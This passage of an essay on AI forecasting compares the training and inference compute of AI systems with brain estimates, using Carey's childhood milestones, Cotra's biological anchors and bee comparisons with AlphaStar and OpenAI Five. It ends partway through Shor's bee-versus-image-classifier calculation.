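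Zanichelli and colleagues draw a related distinction, taken from Sandberg and Bostrom, between simulation and emulation. A simulation in this strict sense produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal processes. Max Schons, who led their project, says in the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. K's network was neither a simulation nor an emulation by these definitions, because it had no outputs to compare with a brain's. Simulation in the strict sense is the relevant standard for AI, because a machine can match human abilities without working like a brain.

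Neuroscientists rarely run these models to find out how much hardware AI needs. The Allen Institute's researchers want to watch how Alzheimer's disease or a seizure spreads through a cortex, and to test treatments on the model before trying them on tissue, Dueweke reports. Feng and colleagues are also interested in epilepsy and drug screening. Some people in the field hope that emulation will lead to AI, perhaps with values closer to human ones, but that would require a model that behaves like a brain.

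The amount of computation a brain simulation uses could still serve as a rough upper bound on what human-level AI needs. If a copy of a brain did everything the original does, human-level AI would need no more computation than the copy, and probably less, because engineers could leave out whatever serves only to keep cells alive. On this view, it doesn't matter that waiting inflates K's figure a thousandfold, since an upper bound can be higher than the true requirement.

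The argument holds only if the simulated neurons are detailed enough. Nobody has shown that a brain made of integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses would think, so 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is an upper bound on the computation needed for that kind of network, not necessarily for a mind. If thinking depends on the branches of each neuron or on chemistry inside the cell, a faithful copy could need more. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are a safer basis because they leave out less, and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 is also lower because it excludes the K computer's idle time.

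Even a sound upper bound on the hardware would apply only to running a finished copy of a brain. The Allen Institute thinks such a copy is probably a few decades away. Emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data center. Researchers would also have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and chemistry, because no existing method can record them all.

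## AlphaGo Zero and the compute of a human childhood

A brain estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a finished mind. To estimate what training one would take, forecasters also need a length of time, and an obvious choice is the time a person takes to grow up. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, multiplied estimates of the brain's speed by eighteen years. He compared the results with the largest training run then known, that of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. If training runs had kept growing at the same rate, they would have reached the middle of his range by about the start of 2022, but they reached it roughly four years later.

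### A 300,000-fold rise

DeepMind, Google's AI company, published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. A neural network identified promising moves and estimated who was winning, and the program used it to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner, so the program played slightly better in the next games. Self-play took a lot of compute because the network ran many hundreds of times for every move.

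In May 2018, OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. AlphaGo Zero used the most, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months (later revised to 3.4), or grown about tenfold a year. Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have produced only a 12-fold increase, according to the original post as quoted by AI Impacts.

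This came partly from faster chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 chips, and going beyond that had limited value. Self-play avoids much of that limit because thousands of practice games can run at the same time. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a US House committee to expect it to continue for another five.

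Carey doubted that anyone could pay for the trend to continue much longer than that. He estimated that the AlphaGo Zero project cost about $10 million and, allowing for cheaper chips, expected the cost of the largest project to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. In five or six years it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialized hardware that made compute 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last at most about another decade.

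### Three milestones

Carey then asked what training runs would pass on the way. His first milestone is a human childhood. AI Impacts had collected brain estimates with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s:

1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 years = 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

Carey rounds this to 7 million. The lowest estimate in the collection, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, comes from Moravec's work and gives 200 petaflop/s-days. The highest, 10^25 FLOP/s, is for simulating the brain's chemistry and gives 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days.

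The second milestone allows for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after about 2.5 million games. If each game took an hour, that is:

2,500,000 hours ÷ 24 ÷ 365 = 285 years

Running a brain for 285 years instead of 18 multiplies every estimate of the compute for a childhood by about 16. On OpenAI's trend, training compute would have grown by that factor in only 14 more months.

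The third milestone is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012. They assumed 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Simulating these neurons for a billion years at only 1 FLOP/s each would take more than 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days. Using the most detailed neuron models would take ten billion times as much.

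| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.1 |
| Childhood, median | 6.6 million | 6 × 10^26 | 3,500 |
| Childhood, highest | 7 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^33 | 3.5 × 10^10 |
| AlphaGo Zero's games, lowest | 3,100 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero's games, median | 100 million | 9 × 10^27 | 56,000 |
| Evolution, simplest neurons | 3.7 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^18 |
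| Evolution, most detailed neurons | 3.7 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^51 | 2 × 10^28 |

The median childhood figure may be too high even under its own assumptions. Carey supports 10^18 FLOP/s by multiplying 10^11 neurons by the 1.2 million FLOP/s of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, but the product is 1.2 × 10^17. Using this product would lower the milestone to about 800,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, a childhood takes about 6,600 petaflop/s-days, less than four times AlphaGo Zero's total.

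### What a childhood's worth of compute leaves out

Carey attaches four assumptions to the childhood milestone. The AI has to learn a wide range of tasks as efficiently as a person, in both compute and data. It needs built-in knowledge similar to a person's, and similar data to learn from. It also needs enough compute to simulate a brain for eighteen years, in enough detail to capture its intellectual abilities. If all four hold, Carey argues, the AI should be able to learn to solve about the same range of problems as an eighteen-year-old.

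OpenAI's trend bears only on the last of these, and AlphaGo Zero illustrates how little we can conclude from it. By the lowest brain estimate, AlphaGo Zero had used more than nine childhoods of compute. Even with Moravec's 1998 estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, a childhood is about 660 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had used nearly three times that. Yet it could only play Go. This isn't evidence against Moravec's estimate, because a system that has seen only Go boards doesn't meet the assumption about data, however good its learning algorithm is.

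The assumption about built-in knowledge is why there is an evolution milestone. A newborn's brain has a structure that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, and someone with no idea how to design a learner might have to repeat that search. Carey thinks human designers will supply most of the design using hardly any compute by comparison. AI companies do use a lot of compute to find good designs, but still very little compared with evolution. If a company's experiments used 100 times as much compute as a final run of 10^27 FLOP, the total would be less than a trillionth of the lowest evolution figure.

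### How the forecast has done

The table extends OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero's publication and compares it with the first models known to have reached each size.

| Training compute, FLOP | Date on OpenAI's trend | First known model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| 10^26 | Mid-2020 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| 6 × 10^26 (median childhood) | Early 2021 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026, or possibly Grok 4, 2025 |
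| 9 × 10^27 (median for AlphaGo Zero's games) | Mid-2022 | None yet |

The first date comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* and the second from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, just under Carey's median. In Epoch AI's database, "confident" means accurate within a factor of three, so Grok 4 could easily be on either side of the median. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more clearly above it. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites *New York Times* figures, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 10^27 calculations for its training, or fifty million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018. That multiple works out to about 9 × 10^26.

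Other models of 2026 are probably about as large. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate assumes 300 megawatts of AI chips, which supply about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, running at 40% of that speed for three months. This gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is how much the companies could have used rather than a measurement of their actual use.

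Growth had slowed to about fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which covers language models since 2020. Slower growth explains only part of the delay, because training runs growing fivefold a year from AlphaGo Zero's level would have passed the median childhood in late 2022. The rest of the delay arose because language models started from a lower level. Epoch AI puts the growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold, so the largest language models began that year at around 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017. OpenAI's trend line ended on an unusually large run, and language models took about three years to catch up with it. By mid-2023, the end of Brockman's five years, the trend would have reached a run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's.

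Developers also spent far less than Carey's limits, which he had presented as upper bounds. Under his assumptions, reaching the median estimate of a human childhood's compute on schedule would have cost between $5 billion and $18 billion. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, and that the most advanced models of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

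There was a second pause in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each numbered GPT model had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, than it had for GPT-4.5's a few months earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Developers had also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra doesn't contradict that, since it is slightly below 10^27 FLOP and may include later stages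 of training.

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculates for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. If each run takes at least 10^25 FLOP, the site could match the median estimate of the compute in a human childhood in less than three months. Colossus 2, running at a third of its peak speed, would need about two weeks to match the childhood and seven months to match the 285 years of Go.

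If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the median for AlphaGo Zero's games in about a year and a half. But Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The compute needed to match evolution remains as far off as Carey thought. If budgets stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving at Epoch AI's current rate of 49% a year, even the lowest evolution figure would take more than 80 years to reach.

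### How much experience a learner needs

Carey's second milestone is about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill level. His factor of 16 compares AlphaGo Zero's games with a whole childhood, but no Go player spends all eighteen years playing, so it doesn't really measure sample efficiency. A professional who played four hours a day for fifteen years would play about 22,000 one-hour games. AlphaGo Zero played 2.5 million, more than 100 times as many. If an AI were that much slower than a person at learning everything, the median milestone would be about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, seven times Carey's figure.

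The figure of 285 years includes only the games played before AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol, about halfway through a series of 4.9 million games. Counting the whole series would raise the figure to about 560 years.

Carey suggests that 2.5 million games overstates the experience a general AI would need, because AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of Go, whereas a general AI could start from what people already know. The original AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, and Carey concludes that it needed about a tenth as many games as its successor. At an hour each, 160,000 games would take about eighteen years, the length of a childhood. But the passage he quotes from DeepMind's paper also describes a later stage of self-play, with 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million. This brings the total to 1.44 million, so starting from human games reduced the number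 needed by less than half, rather than by the nine-tenths that Carey's conclusion implies.

But general intelligence ought to take more experience to learn than Go. A system that does many kinds of task has to learn how a much wider range of things depend on one another, and what to do in far more situations. Carey suggests comparing the sample efficiency of AI on problems it has already solved, then extrapolating according to how much more complicated general intelligence seems. That extrapolation is a guess, and he concludes that human-level AI could arrive either before or after the AlphaGo Zero milestone.

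Experience is also unusually easy to collect in Go, because a program can play itself as many times as its compute budget allows and the rules determine who won. Language models depend mainly on text that people have written. Parekh cites an Epoch AI estimate that the public stock is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will have used it up between 2026 and 2032. A model that needs many examples to learn could therefore run out of text before it runs out of compute.

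Language models need far more text than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 200 million by the age of eighteen. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 50,000 times as many. This comparison makes the model look less efficient than it is, because children also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and no eighteen-year-old can state as many facts in as many languages as the model can.

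Such a model can use as much compute as a human childhood while learning in a very different way. The median milestone comes to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per word when spread over 200 million words, but only about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per token when spread over 15 trillion tokens. The model sees far more examples than a child but does much less computation on each. Carey's milestones don't capture this difference because they measure only total compute, the number of examples multiplied by the computation per example.

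### Whether the extra compute bought enough progress

*Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel's reply to OpenAI's post, argues that OpenAI's trend could just as easily mean that powerful AI was further away than people had thought, although many read it as a sign that it was closer. People already knew how much AI had improved between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If that improvement took eighteen doublings of compute instead of the three or four expected from Moore's law, each doubling had achieved less than people assumed. And because the growth was too expensive to last, progress would probably slow down soon. Garfinkel points out that people draw this pessimistic conclusion in most other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs has not.

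Carey's milestones suggest a possible reply. If abilities appear only once a system has about as much compute as a brain, poor returns below that level reveal little about what happens above it. Garfinkel accepted that such an argument could work, but it would have to estimate the brain's requirement independently, show that AI will reach it before the money runs out, and show that reaching it is nearly sufficient. He thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing. The estimate of the brain's requirement is certainly weak, since the childhood estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude. Even if the argument succeeds, he added, OpenAI's trend only brings the date forward, for example from ten years away to five.

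Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel predicted, but progress didn't. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Part of the faster progress came after pretraining runs had stopped growing. The size of a training run has also become a poor predictor of how models rank. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

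Better algorithms account for much of the difference. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. In translation, a new network design beat one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Garfinkel could answer that this makes the returns on compute look even worse, because algorithms produced some of the progress people credited to hardware. But Carey's spending limits don't apply to algorithmic progress, so it can continue when budgets stop growing.

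Carey also suggested a check that doesn't require an estimate of the brain's compute. If human-level AI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, it should take more than another 300,000-fold rise in compute. He expected a rise of that size to take about six years. Nine years after AlphaGo Zero, GPT-6 Astra used only about 5,600 times as much compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will reach 300,000 times AlphaGo Zero's in about 2029.

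## StarCraft and Dota programs beside the honeybee

Carey compared AI systems with people by the compute needed to train them. Other forecasters compare finished systems with animals, by the size of the network or by the compute it uses while running. Two video-game programs became the standard examples, and people compared them with the honeybee. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds bases and commands an army on a partly hidden map. DeepMind (2019) announced in October that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

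### Where the comparison came from

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared the StarCraft program AlphaStar with a bee. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), AlphaStar has about as much inference compute as a honeybee and seems about equally impressive. Cotra used comparisons like this to judge whether AI needs more computation than a brain for the same ability. She settled on ten times as much, which raised Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain to 10^16 FLOP/s for a human-level AI. Her central forecast for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) was 2052, which now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

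Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared OpenAI Five to a honeybee. His colleague Brockman, in an August 2018 speech, *OpenAI Five intro*, described the program's networks as "about the size of the brain of an ant". Later that month OpenAI doubled the network's main layer, increasing its parameters from 44 million to 157 million. An ant has very roughly a quarter of a bee's neurons, so the ant comparison fits the smaller network about as well as the bee comparison fits the larger one.

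### The size of the programs

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give AlphaStar 139 million parameters, of which it needs only 55 million to play. After each look at the game, the program decides when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, or 2.7 times a second. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the rule that Kaplan and colleagues use for language models, that makes:

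55 million × 2 × 2.7 = 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s

This is probably far too low. Parts of AlphaStar's network apply the same parameters to every unit in a list and every patch of the map, so one parameter can be used in many multiplications per look. Each copy of AlphaStar ran on one high-end consumer graphics chip, which in 2019 meant about 10^13 FLOP/s, and took about 110 milliseconds to respond. The hardware therefore limited it to at most about 10^12 FLOP per look, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

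The calculation is simpler for OpenAI Five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it 159 million parameters. About 84% of them are in a single layer that carries the program's memory from one moment to the next and uses each parameter once per step. A separate copy of the network controls each hero and picks an action 7.5 times a second:

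159 million × 2 × 7.5 = 2.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s per hero, or 1.2 × 10^10 for the team

### The size of the bee

A honeybee has about a million neurons. At a thousand synapses each, that is 10^9 synapses. A second estimate counts only the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle much of its learning and memory. They have roughly 140,000 neurons, and at 7,000 synapses each, the total is again about 10^9. But 7,000 is a figure for human neurons, and the second estimate leaves out the rest of the bee's brain, so the agreement is partly luck.

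If each synapse receives one spike per second and each spike takes one FLOP, as in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, a bee's brain needs 10^9 FLOP/s. Dividing Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain by 100,000, the ratio of human to bee neurons, gives 10^10 FLOP/s. Some forecasters allow 100 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10^11 FLOP/s.

| Measure | One bee | AlphaStar, in bees | OpenAI Five (one hero), in bees |
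|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters against synapses | 10^9 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| FLOP/s, one spike per second | 10^9 | 0.3 to 3,000 | 2.4 |
| FLOP/s, scaled down from a human | 10^10 | 0.03 to 300 | 0.24 |
| FLOP/s, 100 operations per synapse | 10^11 | 0.003 to 30 | 0.024 |

Cotra compared compute and found that AlphaStar used about as much as a bee's brain. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared parameters instead. He rounded AlphaStar's count to 10^8 and called it ten times smaller than a bee's brain, which he thought put its abilities in perspective. AlphaStar seemed to follow rules of thumb more than it planned ahead, and opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating a stupid mistake, but the same is true of insects.

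The two measures disagree because a parameter count doesn't reflect how often the network uses each parameter. OpenAI Five uses 15 FLOP/s per parameter, while a bee's synapse at one spike per second accounts for 1 FLOP/s. The program acts on every fourth frame of the game. If it acted on every frame, it would use four times as much compute with the same number of parameters, so it would be comparable to a larger animal when measured by compute.

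### Cotra's argument from flies and primates

Cotra also used the comparison to judge how far off her estimate of the training compute needed for transformative AI could be. If the true requirement were 10^10 times higher, the AI systems of 2020 should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly, and if it were 10^10 times lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither seemed to be the case, so she thought it fairly unlikely that her estimate was off by several orders of magnitude.

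The argument depends on how training compute grows with the size of the model. Suppose a network with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as much training data. Training compute then grows with the square of size, so an error of a factor of 10^10 in training compute corresponds to an error of a factor of 10^5 in size. If Cotra's estimate were too low by that much, a program she matched with a bee would actually match an animal with about ten neurons. If it were too high, the program would match an animal with 10^11 neurons, as many as a person. AlphaStar is clearly more capable than an animal with ten neurons and less capable in general than a person, so the argument rules out errors this large.

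The comparison is much weaker evidence against smaller errors. A hundredfold error in training compute changes the size of the matching brain by only a factor of ten. That is close to the gap between a bee and a fruit fly, which is about sevenfold by number of neurons, though Cotra took the fly's brain to be 100 times smaller. To detect a hundredfold error, someone would have to tell whether AlphaStar is more like a bee or a fly, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Even a 10,000-fold error would only move the match from a bee to an animal with 100 times as many neurons, or a hundredth as many.

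The comparison also tests only the size of the model. Cotra's training estimates depend just as much on the horizon, her term for how long a learner has to wait to find out how well it did. In Alexander's summary, training a model of the same size takes about 10^30 FLOP if the wait is minutes, 10^33 if it is hours and 10^36 if it is years, and even a perfect match between AlphaStar and a bee would not narrow this millionfold range.

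### Whether anyone can rank a bee and a StarCraft program

Alexander had a more basic complaint about the claim that AlphaStar is as impressive as a bee. "Impressive at what?" he asked. "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

Honeybees don't play StarCraft, but they fly, land on flowers and find their way home, which AlphaStar can't do. James Marshall, whose company Opteran reverse-engineers insect brains, told Digital Trends that bees are "consummate visual navigators" with very sophisticated learning abilities. A bee has to do all this from raw vision, which takes up much of its brain. The game programs hardly need vision. At each step, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers giving the position, health and other properties of everything its team can see. According to Berner and colleagues, using screen images instead would have multiplied the project's computing needs many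 times over.

The programs also had help that bees don't get. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and imitation alone put it in the top 16% of players. OpenAI Five learned by playing itself, but its developers wrote fixed rules for buying items, and it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It was still hard to exploit. In four days of games against the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though opponents had abandoned 3,140 of those it won.

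AlphaStar can support two very different estimates of the human brain's computing power, depending on whether it is compared to a human or a bee. Only about 180 of the 90,000 ranked players on its European server were better. If a top player uses their whole brain for the game, the estimate for a human brain is AlphaStar's own compute, between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If AlphaStar matches a bee, the estimate is 100,000 times higher, between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The higher range is close to Carlsmith's, but it relies on an impression of how clever a bee is. The lower range relies on measured results, but it assumes that StarCraft uses the entire brain, and as with Kasparov and Deep Blue, nobody knows what share of the brain the game uses.

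It would be better to give a bee and a program the same task, which is possible for recognising images.

### GPT-3 as a hedgehog

Language models soon had more parameters than a bee has synapses. A half-joking unit called beepower equals a billion parameters, one for each synapse in a bee. Equating a synapse with a parameter has some basis, since the strength of a synapse holds about five bits of recoverable information, and developers can compress parameters to eight or even four bits without losing much performance.

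| Language model | Parameters | Animal with about as many synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (OpenAI) | About 350 million | Cricket |
| Babbage (OpenAI) | 1.3 billion | Cockroach |
| GPT-3, largest version (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Hedgehog or quail |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | Partridge or ferret |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | Chinchilla |

The animal figures are rough because they count only the forebrain or its insect equivalent and assume 7,000 synapses per neuron in every species. Nobody seems to have counted a chinchilla's synapses, so its figure in the table is based on rabbits of about the same weight.

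GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about as many as 175 honeybees or one hedgehog have synapses. The human cortex has about 140 trillion synapses, 800 times GPT-3's parameter count. Yet GPT-3 wrote fluent English, which no animal except a human can do.

This could mean that parameter counts don't track ability, at least not between brains and machines. They aren't a reliable guide even among machines. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both used about the same training compute, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

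Comparing FLOP/s doesn't resolve the question either, because a language model can write the same text at different speeds. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, it uses as much compute as 350 bees at 10^10 FLOP/s each, and at a hundred tokens a second, as much as 3,500.

### Comparing a system with part of a brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, drew a different lesson. In a 2022 essay he argued that a specialized system should be compared with the part of the brain that does the same job. A language model should be set beside the language areas of the cortex, and a vision model beside the visual cortex. He also thought that the right quantity to compare was training compute:

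P = C × T

C is the number of operations the system performs in one step, and T is the number of steps it spends learning. Cannell claims that the abilities of well-designed brains and networks rise with P. If so, a small network that trains for a long time can match a large one that trains briefly, which would explain how GPT-3 could do so much with about as many parameters as a hedgehog's brain.

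For a bee, Cannell multiplies 10^9 synapses by 100 operations per second per synapse and by the million seconds (about ten days) a bee takes to mature, which gives 10^17 operations. For a human, he multiplies 10^16 operations per second by the 10^9 seconds in thirty years, which gives 10^25 operations. He assigns a tenth of that to the language areas because they are about a tenth of the brain.

The table shows most of his ranking, with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar added. OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days. The AlphaStar figure is an estimate based on the hardware that Vinyals and colleagues describe: 12 groups of 128 processor cores, each core capable of about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, running for 44 days at a third of peak speed.

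| Training compute, FLOP | Brain or brain region | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | Roundworm | |
| 4 × 10^15 | | DQN, which plays Atari games |
| 10^17 | Honeybee | |
| 5 × 10^17 | | AlexNet |
| 10^19 | Lizard | |
| 5 × 10^20 | | AlphaGo |
| 10^21 | Owl monkey's visual cortex | CLIP, a vision model |
| 2 × 10^21 | Cat | |
| 2 × 10^22 | Raven | |
| 7 × 10^22 | | OpenAI Five (added) |
| 10^23 | | AlphaStar (added) |
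| 3 × 10^23 | | GPT-3 |
| 10^24 | Human language areas | |
| 10^25 | Human | |

The formula gives GPT-3 a value about a third of that for the human language areas, which is consistent with its writing well but making mistakes. Cannell judged CLIP's vision to be between an owl monkey's and a person's, and the formula gives it the same value as the monkey's. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which the activity inside language models predicted activity in people's language areas, on some tests as accurately as the noise in the recordings allowed. These studies support his choice to compare language models with those areas, but a model can resemble the areas without needing the same amount of compute.

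The game programs fit Cannell's ranking less well. OpenAI Five has a sixth as many parameters as a honeybee, but its training used 670,000 times as much compute as the bee's and more than three times as much as a raven's. Ravens use tools and make plans, and few people would call OpenAI Five cleverer than one. Cannell could answer that direct comparisons between specialists are mostly meaningless, and that P limits what a system can do but doesn't guarantee it. He even lists the computers that used to secure the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP and learned nothing. But if P is only a limit, a system's place in the table doesn't show how capable it is.

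The position of the brains also depends on a judgement about how to count their operations. Cannell estimates that the signals crossing human synapses amount to about 10^14 operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 because an artificial network performs every multiplication at every step, while most synapses are silent at any moment. Without that adjustment, a human brain performs 10^23 operations by age thirty, and its language areas perform 10^22. GPT-3 would then have used three times as much compute as an entire human brain does by that age, and its mistakes would be much harder to explain.

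Comparing models with individual brain regions can also protect the theory from evidence against it. Cannell acknowledged that the language models of 2022 lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning, but argued that in people these abilities depend on other regions, such as the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. He may be right, but GPT-3 and the language areas do the same job only if the job excludes everything GPT-3 did badly, and Cannell defined the job this way when he already knew what the models could do.

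## Image classifiers tested against bees

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, took an experiment in which honeybees matched pictures by category, found a neural network that does a similar task, and estimated how much computation each used per decision. The estimate for the network was about a thousand times lower. The study, which Shor posted on LessWrong under the username guicost, gave forecasters a conversion factor based on test scores instead of impressions. The figure for the network is about 50 times too low, but a much smaller network would have matched the bees, so the ratio is more reliable than the calculation behind it.

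### Choosing the task

The result depends heavily on the task. A computer needs one FLOP to add two six-digit numbers. A person takes a couple of seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If that ratio held for everything the brain does, human-level AI would need half a FLOP per second. But evolution never selected people for arithmetic, so their slowness at it isn't evidence of how efficiently the brain does other things. Tasks that evolution did select for can bias the comparison the other way, because an animal may be born with much of the relevant knowledge. Nobody can measure how much, whereas a network's developers know exactly what data it has seen.

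Shor wanted something in between and settled on few-shot image classification. The classifier gets a few labelled pictures of each category and then has to label a new picture. With two pictures each of cats, lambs and pigs, for example, the task is "three-way two-shot". Using so few examples tests how well the classifier learns, and Shor thought an AI that learned new tasks quickly might have a large effect on the world. But Shor chose the task mainly because biologists had tested bees on something similar and AI researchers had tested many networks on it.

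### Bees in a maze

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Australian National University, published the bee experiment in 2004. Their maze had three chambers in a row. In the first, a bee saw a sample picture with a small hole in it. It flew through the hole into the second chamber, where it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the far end of the third chamber. Each of these had a tube in its centre, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its answer.

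The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did equally well with identical pictures from sets they had never seen. The researchers then took the sample from one set and the four choices from another, so that only the category matched. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time.

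Zhang and colleagues checked for simpler explanations. The bees could also match colour samples to grey pictures, so they weren't relying on colour alone. When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the feeder by smell.

Shor suspected that the bees scored only 60%, even on identical pictures, because they couldn't see the pictures well. Shor estimated that a bee's eye has a resolution of roughly 100 × 100 pixels. From the second chamber, each picture would have covered only about 20 × 20 of those pixels.

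### A network with a similar task

The closest standard test for networks was CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in 100 categories. In *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019) describe a two-part classifier. A 12-layer network called ResNet-12 turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and a simpler program uses those numbers to separate the categories. The researchers trained the classifier on thousands of small classification tasks, then tested it on 20 categories it had never seen. Given one example from each of five of those categories, it labelled 72.8% of new pictures correctly.

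The network chose among five categories, which is harder than the bees' choice among four. Shor treated a classifier as a set of yes-or-no judgements, one per category, each with the same error rate, and estimated that the bees' 60% would fall to about 55% with a fifth option. The network scored clearly higher than that, but its score was the lowest on the list Shor consulted, where the best was about 90%. Shor also thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder to tell apart because two of the four categories were flowers.

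### A thousand to one

For the network, Shor started from ResNet-18, a similar design that takes about 5 × 10^8 FLOP to process a 112 × 112-pixel picture, and scaled down by the number of layers and pixels:

5 × 10^8 × (12 / 18) × (32 / 112)^2 = 2.7 × 10^7 FLOP

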